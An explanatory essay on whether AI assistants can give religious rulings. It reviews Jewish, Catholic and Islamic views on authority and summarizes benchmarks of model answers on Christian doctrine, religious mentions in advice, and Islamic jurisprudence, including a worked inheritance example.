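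All of this requires practice and people who will object to foolish decisions, but it doesn't require faith. Abraham cites Rabbi Binyamin Lau's complaint that heads of yeshivas, the academies where young men study Talmud, have displaced community rabbis as leaders. The yeshiva heads have bright students who catch errors of logic, but they hear less from older people who would tell them when a valid argument has reached an absurd conclusion. A model whose graders mostly check its arguments is likely to have the same weakness.

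Some rabbis think a good decision also depends on knowing the person who asks. Raskin, a Chabad rabbi in Petach Tikvah, writes in *AI Paskening Halacha* that a rabbi has to know the sources, the details of the question, and how the law applies to the person asking, including how observant and how hard-pressed he is. He thinks a machine can help with the sources but is poor at assessing the person. Rabbi Yuval Cherlow makes a related point about Rabbi Moshe Feinstein's decision to let a blind man bring his guide dog into a synagogue. Cherlow thinks Feinstein saw that he had to let the man in and looked for the legal argument afterward.

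In *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings*, Abraham replies that fitting the law to the person isn't the rabbi's job. The rabbi should lay out the permissible options and the drawbacks of each, and the person should choose. A machine could lay out those options too. But it's hard to leave the choice to the man who had heart surgery. He may be too weak to choose well, which is why the code gives so little weight to his refusal. Abraham's reply works better for people who are healthy and have time to think.

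### What makes an answer binding

A machine might understand a tradition and judge cases well but still have no authority to rule. The three religions differ a great deal in what that authority consists of.

In the Catholic Church, teaching authority, called the Magisterium, belongs to the pope and the bishops in communion with him by virtue of their office. Catholics owe assent to the Magisterium's teaching because of who issued it, even if they find the arguments weak. The Church asks for more assent to some teachings than to others. A dogma such as the divinity of Christ calls for faith, while the Second Vatican Council asked for "religious submission of mind and will" to the pope's ordinary teaching, including most of what he writes in encyclicals. A parish priest who tells the woman that her Church forbids IVF is passing on a teaching that already applied to her, not exercising this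 authority. She could also learn it from a leaflet or a machine, though neither can give her absolution.

The Church's recent documents on AI don't treat looking up a teaching as the problem. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture, says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", whereas people develop judgment through a lived history of moral formation. The note says that only a human being has a conscience and can bear moral responsibility, so people who follow a machine's results remain responsible for the power they have given it. "Currently" suggests that the limit might be temporary, but the note elsewhere calls AI's limits inherent. These points count against letting a machine make the woman's decision, but hardly at all against asking it what *Donum vitae* says.

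Pope Leo XIV followed with an encyclical, which carries more authority than a note. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum novarum*, a response to the Industrial Revolution. In On Point's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*, Father Michael Baggot, a bioethicist who advises the makers of a Catholic chatbot, says Leo warns about work, war and the concentration of power but also tells developers that their work can share in the Creator's. Baggot calls the chatbot a "digital librarian" and says it is not a replacement for the Church's ministers.

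A fatwa is a scholar's answer to someone who asked, and it carries weight because of the scholar's learning and character. In classical Sunni law a judge's verdict binds the parties, but a person who doubts a fatwa may generally ask another scholar. Twelver Shia Muslims have less freedom, since ordinary believers are supposed to choose a senior living jurist and follow his rulings. Al-Nawawi, a 13th-century jurist, required a mufti, the person who gives fatwas, to be a Muslim adult of sound mind, trustworthy and upright as well as learned. A machine can't meet those conditions, however much information it has. But jurists also allowed unqualified people to pass on a qualified person's opinion, and an assistant that names the scholar or school is doing much the same.

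Muslim institutions have mostly treated AI as that sort of messenger or as a research aid. Dubai's Islamic affairs department introduced an automated fatwa service in 2019, starting with about 200 questions on prayer. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state fatwa office, held an international conference in August 2025 on training muftis in the age of AI. Its head, Grand Mufti Nazir Ayyad, accepts that AI can help a mufti but not that it can replace one.

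Jewish law draws the most explicit line between information and a ruling, or psak. Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of The Rabbinate*, a collection of sources, includes a rule about students, who may not issue rulings as freely as their teachers. A student who decides an actual case has issued a ruling, but if someone asks him only whose opinion the law follows, he may say what he thinks. "Do most authorities require small portions on Yom Kippur?" is therefore a request for information, while "May I eat tomorrow?" is a request for a psak. Unlike information, a psak also restricts other rabbis. If one rabbi has declared a particular chicken unkosher, another may not permit it, although the two may still argue about the general rule. In Raz's example, the Catholic who advises his Orthodox friend comes close to issuing a ruling.

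Abraham says that no rabbi has had formal authority of the kind a parliament has since the end of the Sanhedrin, the ancient high court. He says people follow a rabbi's psak, or ruling, as they follow a doctor's advice, because he is probably right. If that is true, a machine that is right as often deserves the same trust. Abraham would test it against practicing rabbis and have it sit the ordination exams. When a reader asked whether the same would apply to a gentile, he replied that he would accept a ruling from a gentile who knew the law and could be relied on to tell the truth.

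Other rabbis disagree. Abraham quotes Rabbi Yaakov Ariel, who holds that only human thought can decide halakha. Ariel cites with approval Rabbi Menashe Klein's view that it is better to have a Torah scroll checked by a person who made a mistake than by a computer that made none. Ariel and Klein presumably mean that checking the scroll is itself a religious act. Abraham finds the view absurd, which it is as a claim about accuracy. Machines have no commandments to fulfill, and ruling is a commandment according to Isaac of Corbeil, a 13th-century French rabbi. Mosaic's *Can Artificial Intelligence Render Decisions of Jewish Law?* (2023) quotes Gil Student on Isaac's view that this commandment falls on anyone capable of ruling when nobody more capable is available.

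A reader named Nir made the same point more forcefully in a comment on Abraham's column. Halakha, he wrote, concerns a person and the God who commands him, so he would take a ruling only from someone who is also under the commandments. He would refuse a machine's ruling even if it were correct. Nir objects to obeying a machine, so making it more accurate wouldn't answer him. He could still ask it what Auerbach wrote about risk, then take the question to his rabbi.

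Some Hasidic leaders go further and forbid AI tools altogether. Israel365 News' *25 major rabbis rule it’s forbidden to use AI* reports on a letter in which more than a dozen rabbis of the Skver sect forbade them, comparing them to unfiltered internet access. Their concern is what their followers might read, not who may issue a psak.

### Unbelieving experts and settled questions

Many people have mastered a religion's law or theology without believing in it. Wael Hallaq, who comes from a Christian family in Nazareth, is one of the most influential historians of Islamic law. Anthony Kenny left the Catholic priesthood, became an agnostic and went on writing respected books about Aquinas. Both are good evidence that understanding doesn't require faith, but weaker evidence about machines, because Kenny trained as a priest in Rome and Hallaq grew up with Muslim neighbors. Scholars of Babylonian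 law may be a closer comparison, since they have only clay tablets to learn from. They can reconstruct a great deal, but no Babylonian can correct their mistakes. A language model has an advantage over them, because living rabbis, muftis and priests can check its answers.

Many questions believers ask don't need a ruling. A Muslim who wants to know how many units the obligatory dawn prayer has can find the answer, two, in any handbook. A Catholic of 65 doesn't have to fast on Good Friday, because canon law ends the obligation at 59. It makes little difference whether an imam, a neighbor or a machine answers such questions, because whoever answers is only reporting an existing rule.

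A model's answer may make a question look settled when it isn't. A writer in J. Weekly asked a model about a Sabbath problem with his only exit. In nine seconds it gave him 327 words and four suggestions, such as setting off a sensor indirectly or pressing a button with a knuckle. The last was to ask his local Orthodox rabbi. He writes that the reply would have seemed final if he hadn't known better. Halakha recognizes indirect and unusual actions as categories, but each has conditions, and someone has to find out whether his exit meets them.

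Sending every question to a rabbi can be a mistake too. Suppose the man who had heart surgery wakes at three in the morning on Yom Kippur, feeling faint, and types that he needs to drink but doesn't know if he may. "Please consult your rabbi" would be bad advice by the standards of halakha. Shneur Zalman's code says to feed a sick person as soon as he says he needs it. Melamed worries that careless doctors excuse too many people from the fast, but he still tells a patient to eat and drink if he has had such advice and can't check it before the fast begins. The assistant should tell the man that Jewish law requires him to drink now, and that he should call an ambulance if the faintness doesn't pass.

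## What assistants say when the user names no tradition

The man who woke on Yom Kippur made it clear which law he was asking about, but many people name no tradition. They type "Who is Jesus?" or "How do I forgive a friend who hurt me?" and get the assistant's default response.

Much of the research measuring these defaults comes from religious groups. An evangelical network, a company that sells software to churches, and a consortium of religious universities have each asked leading models questions without naming a tradition. All three disliked the answers, but they measured different things, and their numbers are easy to misread.

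### Questions about Jesus and God

In September 2025, the Gospel Coalition, a network of evangelical Protestants, published a small test called the *AI Christian Benchmark*. It uses seven questions that people have often typed into Google: who Jesus is, what the gospel is, whether God exists, why he allows suffering, whether Jesus rose from the dead, whether Jesus was a real person, and whether the Bible is reliable. The testers put these questions to the free versions of seven AI platforms without adding context. Seven Christian scholars graded the replies by hand, on a scale up to 100.

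The scale measures agreement with Christian doctrine. A score of 65 or more means a reply broadly reflects the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of faith that Catholics, Orthodox Christians and most Protestants share. A score of 80 or more means it also reflects the Gospel Coalition's founding documents and the historic Protestant confessions. A faithful Catholic answer to "What is the gospel?" might therefore score below 80.

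In Graham's summary of the *AI Christian Benchmark*, DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity, an AI search service, tied for the highest overall score with 64. They were followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (61), OpenAI's GPT-4o (59), xAI's Grok 4 (52), Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet (50), and a Meta model listed as Llama 3.7 (40). No platform averaged 65, although the Gospel Coalition describes the top two as broadly consistent with the Creed.

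When the testers asked "Who is Jesus?", most of Claude's replies opened with the same sentence, and so did most of GPT-4o's. Both models described Jesus as "believed by Christians to be the Son of God", which is an attitude report. GPT-4o sometimes went on to give Christian, Islamic, historical, Jewish and non-religious perspectives. The Gospel Coalition calls this the "all sides" approach. It closely resembles the survey of positions on contraception that critics of third-person reporting object to.

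The graders did not mark models down just for attributing claims. DeepSeek did much better than the others on the resurrection, even though it attributed its claims throughout, replying "yes, according to the teachings of Christianity" and adding that the resurrection is "considered fact by believers". Other models seem to have lost marks for how much space they gave to other religions and skeptics, and for opening and closing with remarks about how controversial the question is.

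Some of the grading also seems to depend on what a reply leads the reader to believe. The Gospel Coalition found Gemini's answers fairly consistent with the Creed but objected that they "would likely not lead someone toward the Christian faith". A Muslim or a public school teacher wouldn't count that as a defect. So a low score can mean that a model misrepresented Christianity, or just that it explained Islam as well.

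Sorting platforms by where they lead readers is imprecise. In the 2025 report, two platforms guide readers toward Christianity, three guide them away and two take all sides. In slides for the G20 Interfaith Forum in June 2026, the Gospel Coalition gives the results of the same test as two toward, two away and three pluralist.

Unlike the other questions, "Was Jesus a real person?" is about history. Nearly all historians who study the period think he existed, so an assistant should say so to anyone who asks. Llama usually began by calling his existence "a topic of ongoing debate among scholars and historians", which is misleading whether or not Christianity is true.

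Repeated stock openings don't show that anyone at the AI companies wrote them or was thinking about religion. The Gospel Coalition thinks people at the companies put them there deliberately, since it considers repeated sentences mathematically improbable. That argument is weak because a language model picks likely words, and when many people ask the same short question, the most likely first sentence can easily be the same each time. Training on graded answers strengthens such habits. Even so, the companies' training probably explains much of the difference between platforms.

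The organization acknowledges that it hurried to publish, asked only seven questions, and kept the sample small enough to grade by hand.

### The same questions under two rubrics

Gloo, a Nasdaq-listed company, sells software and AI tools to churches and other Christian organizations. Its researchers ran a much larger test in December 2025, putting 807 questions to 20 models (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*). The questions cover seven parts of life, from faith to money. About 43% have a factual answer, and the rest ask for advice or reflection.

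Other language models graded the advice. For one set of scores, Gloo told them to judge as secular experts in each subject, using a rubric for general well-being. For the other, it told them to judge as Christian experts, using a rubric that rewards biblical grounding and theological coherence. The tested models averaged 78 under the general rubric and 61 under the Christian one. Every one scored 10 to 22 points lower under the Christian rubric.

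The table gives the average scores for each part of life. The last column comes from Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), which covers a second run with 36 models.

| Part of life | General rubric, Dec. 2025 | Christian rubric, Dec. 2025 | Drop, Dec. 2025 | Drop, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 79 | 48 | 31 | 30 |
| Happiness | 82 | 61 | 21 | 16 |
| Meaning | 74 | 55 | 19 | 15 |
| Finances | 83 | 67 | 16 | 12 |
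| Relationships | 84 | 73 | 11 | 9 |
| Character | 66 | 56 | 10 | 9 |
| Health | 80 | 75 | 5 | 6 |

Skytland and colleagues attribute the drop to "procedural secularism," which they define as a pattern of response that avoids explicit commitments about God or ultimate reality, puts individual autonomy and subjective well-being first, and relies on the moral language of therapy or general consensus.

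In one example, a person is struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical reply calls forgiveness "a powerful tool for your own healing" and suggests keeping a journal or seeing a therapist. The reply that scores well under the Christian rubric says "Scripture calls us to forgive as we have been forgiven" and recommends prayer and perhaps talking to a pastor.

The typical reply presents forgiveness as something people do for their own sake, without attributing that view to anyone. A Christian who thinks that people owe forgiveness to others because God forgave them may reasonably find the reply less neutral than it looks.

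The high-scoring reply has a different problem, because the model writes "us" as though it and the user were both Christians, when the user never mentioned being one. Defenders of attribution consider this kind of committed answer dishonest from a machine. Skytland and colleagues don't show how the judges would have scored a reply that said, "Many people forgive for the sake of their own peace. Christian teaching goes further and holds that we owe it to others because God has forgiven us." That reply would inform a Christian user without assuming that every user is Christian.

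The 17-point drop is the difference between scores on two rubrics, so it doesn't mean that the models did worse at anything. Answers will nearly always score lower on a rubric that rewards explicitly Christian grounding if the question didn't ask for it, and the same is presumably true of a Buddhist rubric. Skytland and colleagues accept that the drop isn't a sign of lost ability, and they propose building benchmarks for other traditions. Until those exist, we can't tell from these scores whether models are further from Christianity than from Islam or Buddhism.

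The way Gloo combines scores makes the faith result look worse still. According to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Insights Report* (2025), the score for each part of life is a geometric mean of three others:

D = (O × S × T)^(1/3)

For faith, O is the share of factual questions about religion that the model gets right, and S is the grade for its written answers to questions about faith. T is the faith judge's grade for the model's answers on other subjects, such as budgeting or grief, when the judge considers them relevant. If a model gets 90 for O, 50 for S and 25 for T, the ordinary average is 55 but the geometric mean is 48, because a single low score pulls the geometric mean down more.

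Gloo found that scores for faith were only 18 to 39 under the Christian rubric. So a model can know a lot of Christian doctrine and still score badly because it rarely mentions God when giving advice about money. One model lost marks for its answer to "How can I get back to being productive?" because it didn't mention confession or self-sacrificial love. Some Christians would welcome those topics in an answer about productivity, but others would find them odd there.

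Using language models as judges causes further problems. Skytland and colleagues found that the two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, mostly ranked models in the same order, but both come from OpenAI and may miss the same things. The June report also shows that scores can change a lot for no obvious reason. On several faith questions, GPT OSS 120B went from 0 in December to the 70s and 80s in June. OpenAI has published this model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they don't change between tests, so the difference must come from chance, from how Gloo ran the model, or from the judges. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, rose from 66 to 78 under the Christian rubric while its general score barely changed. Gloo leaves GPT-5.2 out of its comparison of models tested both times.

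The narrower gaps in June don't show that developers have moved toward Christian answers. Gloo thinks the most likely reason is that it tested different models, since two with the widest gaps in December were no longer available. The faith gap hardly changed.

Gloo also has a commercial interest in the results. When Gloo (2025) announced the benchmark, it advertised models it had tuned on Christian material and said they beat the others on faith by more than 30 points. The company wrote the rubric and ran the test itself. That is no reason to think the scores are false, but a church choosing software should want someone else to repeat the test.

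### When the question doesn't mention religion

In May 2026 researchers at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities published the AllFaith benchmark. They asked the simpler question of whether models bring up religion at all. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, gave 27 models 150 questions on matters such as grief, marriage and honesty, none of them directly about religion. A model got full credit for mentioning any religion, religious practice or religious leader, however briefly. The mean score was 0.084 out of 1, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion.

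CEFE-AI (2026), the universities' consortium, summarizes an answer to a person who wrote, "I'm having an affair with my co-worker. Do I need to stop?" The answer lists risks, beginning with company policy and a possible harassment claim, then moving to the devastation the affair could cause at home and the stress of keeping it secret. Judging by the summary, the answer never says that deceiving a husband or wife is wrong, which many atheists would have told the person immediately.

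The same slides include an answer about happiness that got full marks, with the explanation that it "includes a reference to Buddhism". The long answer mentions Buddhism alongside Stoicism as one of several sources of calm, so a Buddhist might not think her tradition had contributed much to it.

The researchers chose the questions in a way that made a low score likely, so the mean of 0.084 is less damning than it seems given how low the bar is. Most of the questions came from a public collection of more than 800,000 conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers had a language model search these for serious personal questions and keep a question only if religion "likely SHOULD be part of the answer". After more filtering, and after adding questions from religious contributors, they had 343. They then compared what people expected with what models did, and kept the 150 questions with the greatest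 mismatch. That may be a sensible way to build a tool for tracking improvement, but 0.084 is not an estimate of how often models mention religion when people ask for advice.

The expectations come from a survey of 1,125 Americans. Each person read ten of the 343 questions and rated, from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. The average rating was about 3, or "maybe". BYU announced that "most people expect religious perspectives" in answers to ethics questions, which is a generous reading of that average. According to figures in Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*, only 45% expected religion in answers to ethics questions such as whether friends may lie to each other. The survey also asked about questions that might come up "in conversation between two ordinary people", not with an AI assistant, and people can expect an answer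 to mention religion without wanting it to.

Wingate and colleagues say that their two scales aren't strictly comparable, so they instead tested whether models tend to mention religion on the questions where people most expect it. The correlation over all 343 questions was 0.257, so people's expectations account for about 7% of the variation in the models' scores. This correlation is better evidence than the gap in averages because it doesn't depend on choosing the worst questions. It suggests that models, besides mentioning religion rarely, are poor at identifying when people would think it relevant.

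The evidence conflicts on which topics lead models to mention religion. Wingate and colleagues conclude that models treat religion as a philosophical topic, bringing it up for death and the meaning of life but seldom for grief or marriage. Their benchmark results suggest the opposite. Axios reports that models mentioned religion in 16% of answers about grief and loss, while Deseret News reports 3% for existential questions. The conclusion may cover all 343 questions and the results only the final 150. If models readily mention religion when someone asks what happens after death, such questions would show little mismatch, and the researchers would have dropped many of them from the final set.

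Two examples that the researchers present as omissions are also doubtful. In one, a person writes that they made many mistakes in the past year, and GPT-5.4's suggestions include talking to a "spiritual advisor". The judge, another language model, counted this as no mention of religion. In the other, a person asks how old the universe is and the model answers about 13.8 billion years. The researchers would have liked it to acknowledge creation stories, but the question has a factual answer, and a believer who wanted to discuss Genesis could easily ask.

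The case for mentioning religion is better when the user is grieving. In an interview with Sinai and Synapses, David Wingate of Brigham Young says that assistants readily send people to friends, family and books but not to a pastor, rabbi or imam. He worries that people will become lonelier as they confide in machines. A congregation can bring meals to a widow and sit with her, which an assistant can't do. That is a reason to tell her about this source of help, and the assistant can do so without taking a view about God.

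His interviewer, DZ Kalman, suggests that companies may think it safer to leave all religions out until the user mentions one, because religions disagree. Wingate suspects that this behavior emerged from training without anyone deciding on it. He and his colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about how their models should behave. He says he could accept a policy he disagreed with, as long as a company had thought about it and written it down.

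### Answering from the tradition a question implies

The Gospel Coalition proposes that when a question mentions religion, an assistant should work out which religion the question implies and answer from within it. The assistant would end by saying, in a few lines, whose perspective it has given and asking whether the user wanted another. The Gospel Coalition wants this for every religion and asks for no preference for its own.

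This proposal works well for "What is the gospel?" A person who asks that almost certainly wants to know what Christians mean by the word, and a survey of other religions wouldn't help. It works less well for "Who is Jesus?" Muslims honor Jesus as a prophet but deny that he is the Son of God, so a Muslim teenager in Jakarta who typed the question could get an answer that contradicts her religion. "Does God exist?" doesn't imply a particular religion, "Is it wrong to use IVF?" doesn't imply that the person is religious at all, and the AllFaith questions avoid religious words altogether. So the proposal covers only some of the questions on which people complain about defaults.

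The disclosure also comes too late. If an assistant says whose answer it is giving only in the last lines, a person who stops reading early may take the answer for the assistant's own view. An opening phrase such as "In Christian teaching" would prevent that. DeepSeek's answer on the resurrection began similarly and still beat the other platforms' answers.

The Gospel Coalition says that answers about a religion should follow "the consensus of its adherents". Taken literally, this is the wrong standard. Most American Catholics think the Church should allow birth control, so an assistant that followed their consensus would tell a Catholic woman that she may use it. If a scandal or a popular film changed the consensus, the answer would have to change too, even if no pope or council had said anything new.

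The Gospel Coalition doesn't use this standard either. Its graders marked answers against the Nicene Creed and Protestant confessions, not against a poll of Christians. About half the world's Christians are Catholic, so a poll that included them would be unlikely to produce the documents on which a score of 80 is based. The organization also complains that language models mistake "the common for the true", and notes that the majority was once wrong about slavery. The organization probably means something like the settled teaching of a religion, which would be a much better standard.

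Who settles the teaching depends on the religion. Catholics have the Magisterium, while rabbis disagree even about whether Jews may drive to synagogue on the Sabbath. Sunni jurists treat consensus as a source of law, but they generally mean the agreement of qualified scholars, not of all Muslims. Protestants have no common authority beyond the Bible, and they disagree about baptism and divorce. An assistant should therefore follow whatever the tradition treats as authoritative and, where there are several authorities, say which one it is following.

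Wingate would like assistants to make an offer too, but in the opposite order. An assistant would answer a question about grief in ordinary terms, then offer to explore religious perspectives. The two ideas fit together well. If a question plainly belongs to one tradition, the assistant answers from that tradition, says so, and offers others. If it belongs to none, the assistant gives general advice and mentions religious help where many people would want it. The offer should be rare enough that people notice it. An assistant answering five questions about a funeral doesn't need to mention clergy each time, and someone who has said that she left her church after a priest abused her may not want to hear about clergy at all.

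### What changes when the user names Christianity

The Gospel Coalition says in its report that every platform "is capable of giving 100/100 responses with additional context", for example if the user asks for an answer consistent with the Nicene Creed. That includes Llama, which averaged 40. The Gospel Coalition left such prompts out of the benchmark because it wanted to see what models do without help, so it gives no scores to support this claim. If the claim is right, the low scores reflect what models say when the user names no tradition and have almost nothing to do with what they know.

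Gloo's results fit with this. The models did well on factual questions about Christianity but lost marks on advice. Skytland and colleagues note that models can write as believers when directly asked. They didn't test how adding "respond from a Christian perspective" to a prompt would change the scores, which they call a significant open question.

Graham and Noble (2026), in *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, report on a later test of 46 models by the Gospel Coalition's Keller Center and French-language partner. This test covered ethics as well as theology. Ethics scores changed significantly when the testers added "according to Christianity" or "in Christianity" to a question. Without those words, models still tended toward pluralist answers, which Graham and Noble consider unhelpful on basic questions. They suggest "principled pluralism" instead, a phrase some Reformed Christians use for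 letting people of each worldview speak on its own terms in public life. Chinese models, which had led on theology in 2025, no longer outperformed Silicon Valley models.

An operator or a user can change the default with a few words, but they have to know that they need to. A seminary student will think to mention the Creed, but someone who went to church as a child and now wonders whether to go back may just ask whether God exists. She will get whatever the developer's training produces and may not realize that a different wording would have brought a different answer.

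Together, the tests suggest that when a question mentions Jesus or God, many models attribute religious claims to believers and set other views beside them. When a question is about grief or forgiveness, they mostly give secular advice without attributing it to anyone. Critics who think that attribution favors liberals would expect this combination. But none of the tests counted attributed and unattributed moral claims in the same replies, so the asymmetry those critics allege has not been measured. It could also differ a good deal between models, since Grok 4.20 mentioned religion far more often than most of the others.

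The evidence on defaults is also aging. The Gospel Coalition's first test used models from mid-2025, and when Wingate gave his interview he had not yet rerun the AllFaith questions on newer ones. He also calls the lack of any history with the user a severe limitation. He compares it to a person walking into a library and telling a librarian who has never met her that she is grieving. If an assistant has memory, the same model may give quite different advice to a Catholic who has mentioned Mass a dozen times.

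A model that scores low when the user names no tradition may still be able to answer from inside one. Nor does a perfect score when the user names a tradition prove that the model can reason within it. For example, a model can restate the Nicene Creed, which is among the most widely copied texts in Christianity, without being able to work out whether Catholic teaching allows a procedure that a clinic has offered a woman.

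## How well models apply religious law on its own terms

Researchers who want to know whether models can reason within a tradition tend to test them on law, because a model can recite a creed from memory but has to work out how to divide an estate for each different family. Most published tests use fiqh, or Islamic jurisprudence, whose schools have recorded their rulings and reasons for more than a thousand years.

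### What to look for in an answer

A tester can check whether a model does what a good jurist does, but can't directly observe whether it thinks like one. The examples here come from two of the main tests, presented in *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) and *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026).

- A jurist keeps to one school's reasoning. When the Negus, the ruler of Abyssinia, died, the Prophet said a funeral prayer for him from far away. Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists conclude that Muslims may pray for someone whose body is elsewhere, while Hanafi and Maliki jurists think this was a privilege of the Prophet. An answer for a Hanafi has to follow the second reading throughout.
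- A jurist extends rules to new cases. Someone who knows that people may not sell what they don't own should be able to say whether a man may sell a car he intends to buy next week.
- A jurist cites real books for what they really contain.
- A jurist rejects false premises. If a student asks how *Bada'i al-Sana'i*, "the major Maliki work", organizes the law, the teacher first says that the book is Hanafi.
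- A jurist admits ignorance. According to a proverb among Muslim jurists, whoever says "I don't know" already has half of knowledge.

### Dividing one man's estate

Suppose a man dies and leaves a wife, two daughters and both parents. After the funeral, his debts and any bequests, $216,000 remains. The Quran gives a widow one-eighth if her husband had children. Two or more daughters without a brother share two-thirds, and each parent gets one-sixth. Together that is more than he left:

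1/8 + 2/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 3/24 + 16/24 + 4/24 + 4/24 = 27/24

The four main Sunni schools reduce every share in the same proportion, much as creditors split what is left of a bankrupt business. They divide the estate into 27 parts instead of 24, so the wife's three parts shrink from an eighth of the estate to a ninth. IslamWeb's *Division of inheritance among father, mother, wife and two daughters* (2016), a fatwa for a family just like this one, gives the same result. It calls the case the Pulpit Question because Ali, the Prophet's son-in-law, is said to have solved it while giving a sermon.

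Twelver Shia jurists reject this method, also citing Ali. They argue that God, who can count the grains of sand, would not have assigned shares that exceed the whole. A wife's share has already fallen from a quarter to an eighth because there are children, and they hold that neither it nor the parents' sixths can fall any further. Daughters have no such minimum, since with a brother they divide what remains, so here they get the other 13 of the 24 parts.

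Iran's Civil Code, which follows Twelver law, confirms this. It sets the same starting shares, and Article 914 provides that if the estate is too small to cover them, "the deficiency falls on the daughter or the two daughters" (translation from Iran Data Portal's *Inheritance Law*).

| Heir | Starting share | Sunni law | Twelver law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wife | 1/8 | 3/27 ($24,000) | 3/24 ($27,000) |
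| Father | 1/6 | 4/27 ($32,000) | 4/24 ($36,000) |
| Mother | 1/6 | 4/27 ($32,000) | 4/24 ($36,000) |
| Two daughters together | 2/3 | 16/27 ($128,000) | 13/24 ($117,000) |

To tell the widow what she will get, a model has to apply one school's rules to her own family. It can't get her share from what "Muslims believe," because most Muslims have never worked out such a case, and those who have disagree about it. A Sunni widow who relied on the sentence "Muslims believe that a widow with children inherits one-eighth" would expect $3,000 too much. If a model took her share from Twelver law and everyone else's from Sunni law, the shares would add up to $219,000, more than the $216,000 estate.

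Even within Twelver law, the answer may depend on what the man owned. Under Article 946, as Iran amended it in 2009, a widow with children gets an eighth of the movable property itself, but for land and buildings she gets only an eighth of their price. According to WikiShia, some Shia jurists let her inherit a share of the land and buildings themselves. A careful response would include questions about whether he owned a house and which jurist she follows.

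### Why models explain reasons better than they list conditions

For their benchmark, Elmahjub and colleagues had an expert in Islamic law read 38 books from seven schools, written between the eighth century and the present. The expert's 271 questions and answers became 718 test items. Nine models answered these without access to any books, and another model, OpenAI's o3, graded the replies against the expert's answers.

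GPT-5 did best, averaging 67.65% correct across 13 tasks after seeing a few worked examples. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 31% right. GPT-5's average gives each task equal weight, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. o3 flagged 21.25% of GPT-5's answers as hallucinated, but that figure includes ordinary mistakes, because the researchers counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, along with partly right answers that contained something invented.

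The tasks tell us more than the average does. These are the scores of the two best models after they had seen examples:

| Task | Items | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a named book discusses a concept | 267 | 94% | 91% |
| Say whether the author mentions another jurist's opinion, and whose | 83 | 47% | 35% |
| List the exact conditions for something, such as a valid contract | 34 | 47% | 38% |
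| Explain the reason behind a ruling | 63 | 78% | 75% |
| Apply a rule to new facts | 12 | 50% | 58% |

The models did worse at listing conditions than at explaining rulings, though students of Islamic law learn the lists first. Many books explain that Islamic law restricts selling one debt for another mainly to prevent usury and uncertainty, so a model can draw on all of them and word a good explanation in many acceptable ways. A list in one 11th-century manual has a single correct version and looks much like the lists in other manuals. A model that has only partly memorized it will tend to fill the gap with a condition that sounds right. The researchers made this more likely by choosing books that are less common online.

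A scholar would look these lists up, so the low scores on them are evidence of poor memory more than of poor reasoning. Someone who relies on a wrong answer is misled in either case.

The researchers illustrate the problem with a *salam* contract, in which a buyer pays now for goods the seller will deliver later. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which conditions Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, required according to al-Quduri's manual. The expert's answer lists six conditions. Claude's list included two others, that the goods be available and that the parties name the place of delivery, and the researchers counted both as hallucinations.

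That verdict is doubtful. SeekersGuidance's *What Are the Conditions and Contemporary Applications of a “Salam” Sale?* lists the place of delivery among the Shafi'i conditions, so the model may have confused two schools rather than invented a condition. But Hanafi sources also include this condition. An anonymous summary of al-Quduri's manual on islam.wiki lists an agreed place of delivery, and the *Hidaya*, a standard Hanafi work that builds on his text, requires one for goods that are costly to transport. Hanafi jurists also generally require the goods to be on the market from the day of the contract until delivery. The expert's answer therefore looks incomplete, and the benchmark's main example of fabrication may be a correct statement of Hanafi law. Two other experts regraded 140 replies and mostly agreed with o3's grades, but they used the same reference answers.

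One questionable item doesn't overturn a 30-point gap between explaining and listing. The results on new facts are much less reliable, because there were only 12 questions. Claude got ten right without examples and seven with them, while GPT-5 went from nine to six. The benchmark hardly measures the ability to handle new facts, which matters most for whether a model can "go on and go further", as MacIntyre put it.

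### Four schools in two languages

Atif and colleagues tested whether models can correctly state a given school's ruling on a question of Islamic law. They took 120 questions, mostly about worship, from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia that sets out the positions of the four main Sunni schools. Six models answered each question for each school, in English and in Arabic.

In English, GPT-4o did best, giving a fully correct answer 46% of the time. It did much better for the Hanafi school (56%) than for the Maliki school (37%), which most Muslims in North and West Africa follow. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a similar gap, 50% to 34%. The researchers suspect the gap exists because the web has more Hanafi material. Fanar, a model from Qatar that focuses on Arabic, scored 35% for both schools, so the gap isn't inevitable.

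The models did worse in Arabic, even though the source was in Arabic. GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers fell to 28%, but its share of completely wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%. Most of the change was from fully to partly correct, and a model could lose full marks just for adding relevant information that nobody had asked for. So the drop probably overstates how much worse the advice was.

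The test also missed a kind of mistake that a jurist would notice. In Hanafi law, a *wajib* act is a duty one grade below the strictest kind, *fard*, while the other schools generally use the two words for the same thing. The grading instructions didn't mention this difference, so the grader might not have noticed if a model used one school's vocabulary to state another school's rule.

### False premises and saying "I don't know"

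Elmahjub and colleagues included 51 trick questions in their test, each containing a mistake. In one, they stated that a marriage needs four male witnesses and asked what happens if only three are present. Two are enough, so a jurist would correct the question before answering it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted the mistake in four of the trick questions, GPT-5 in nine, and OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, in 44.

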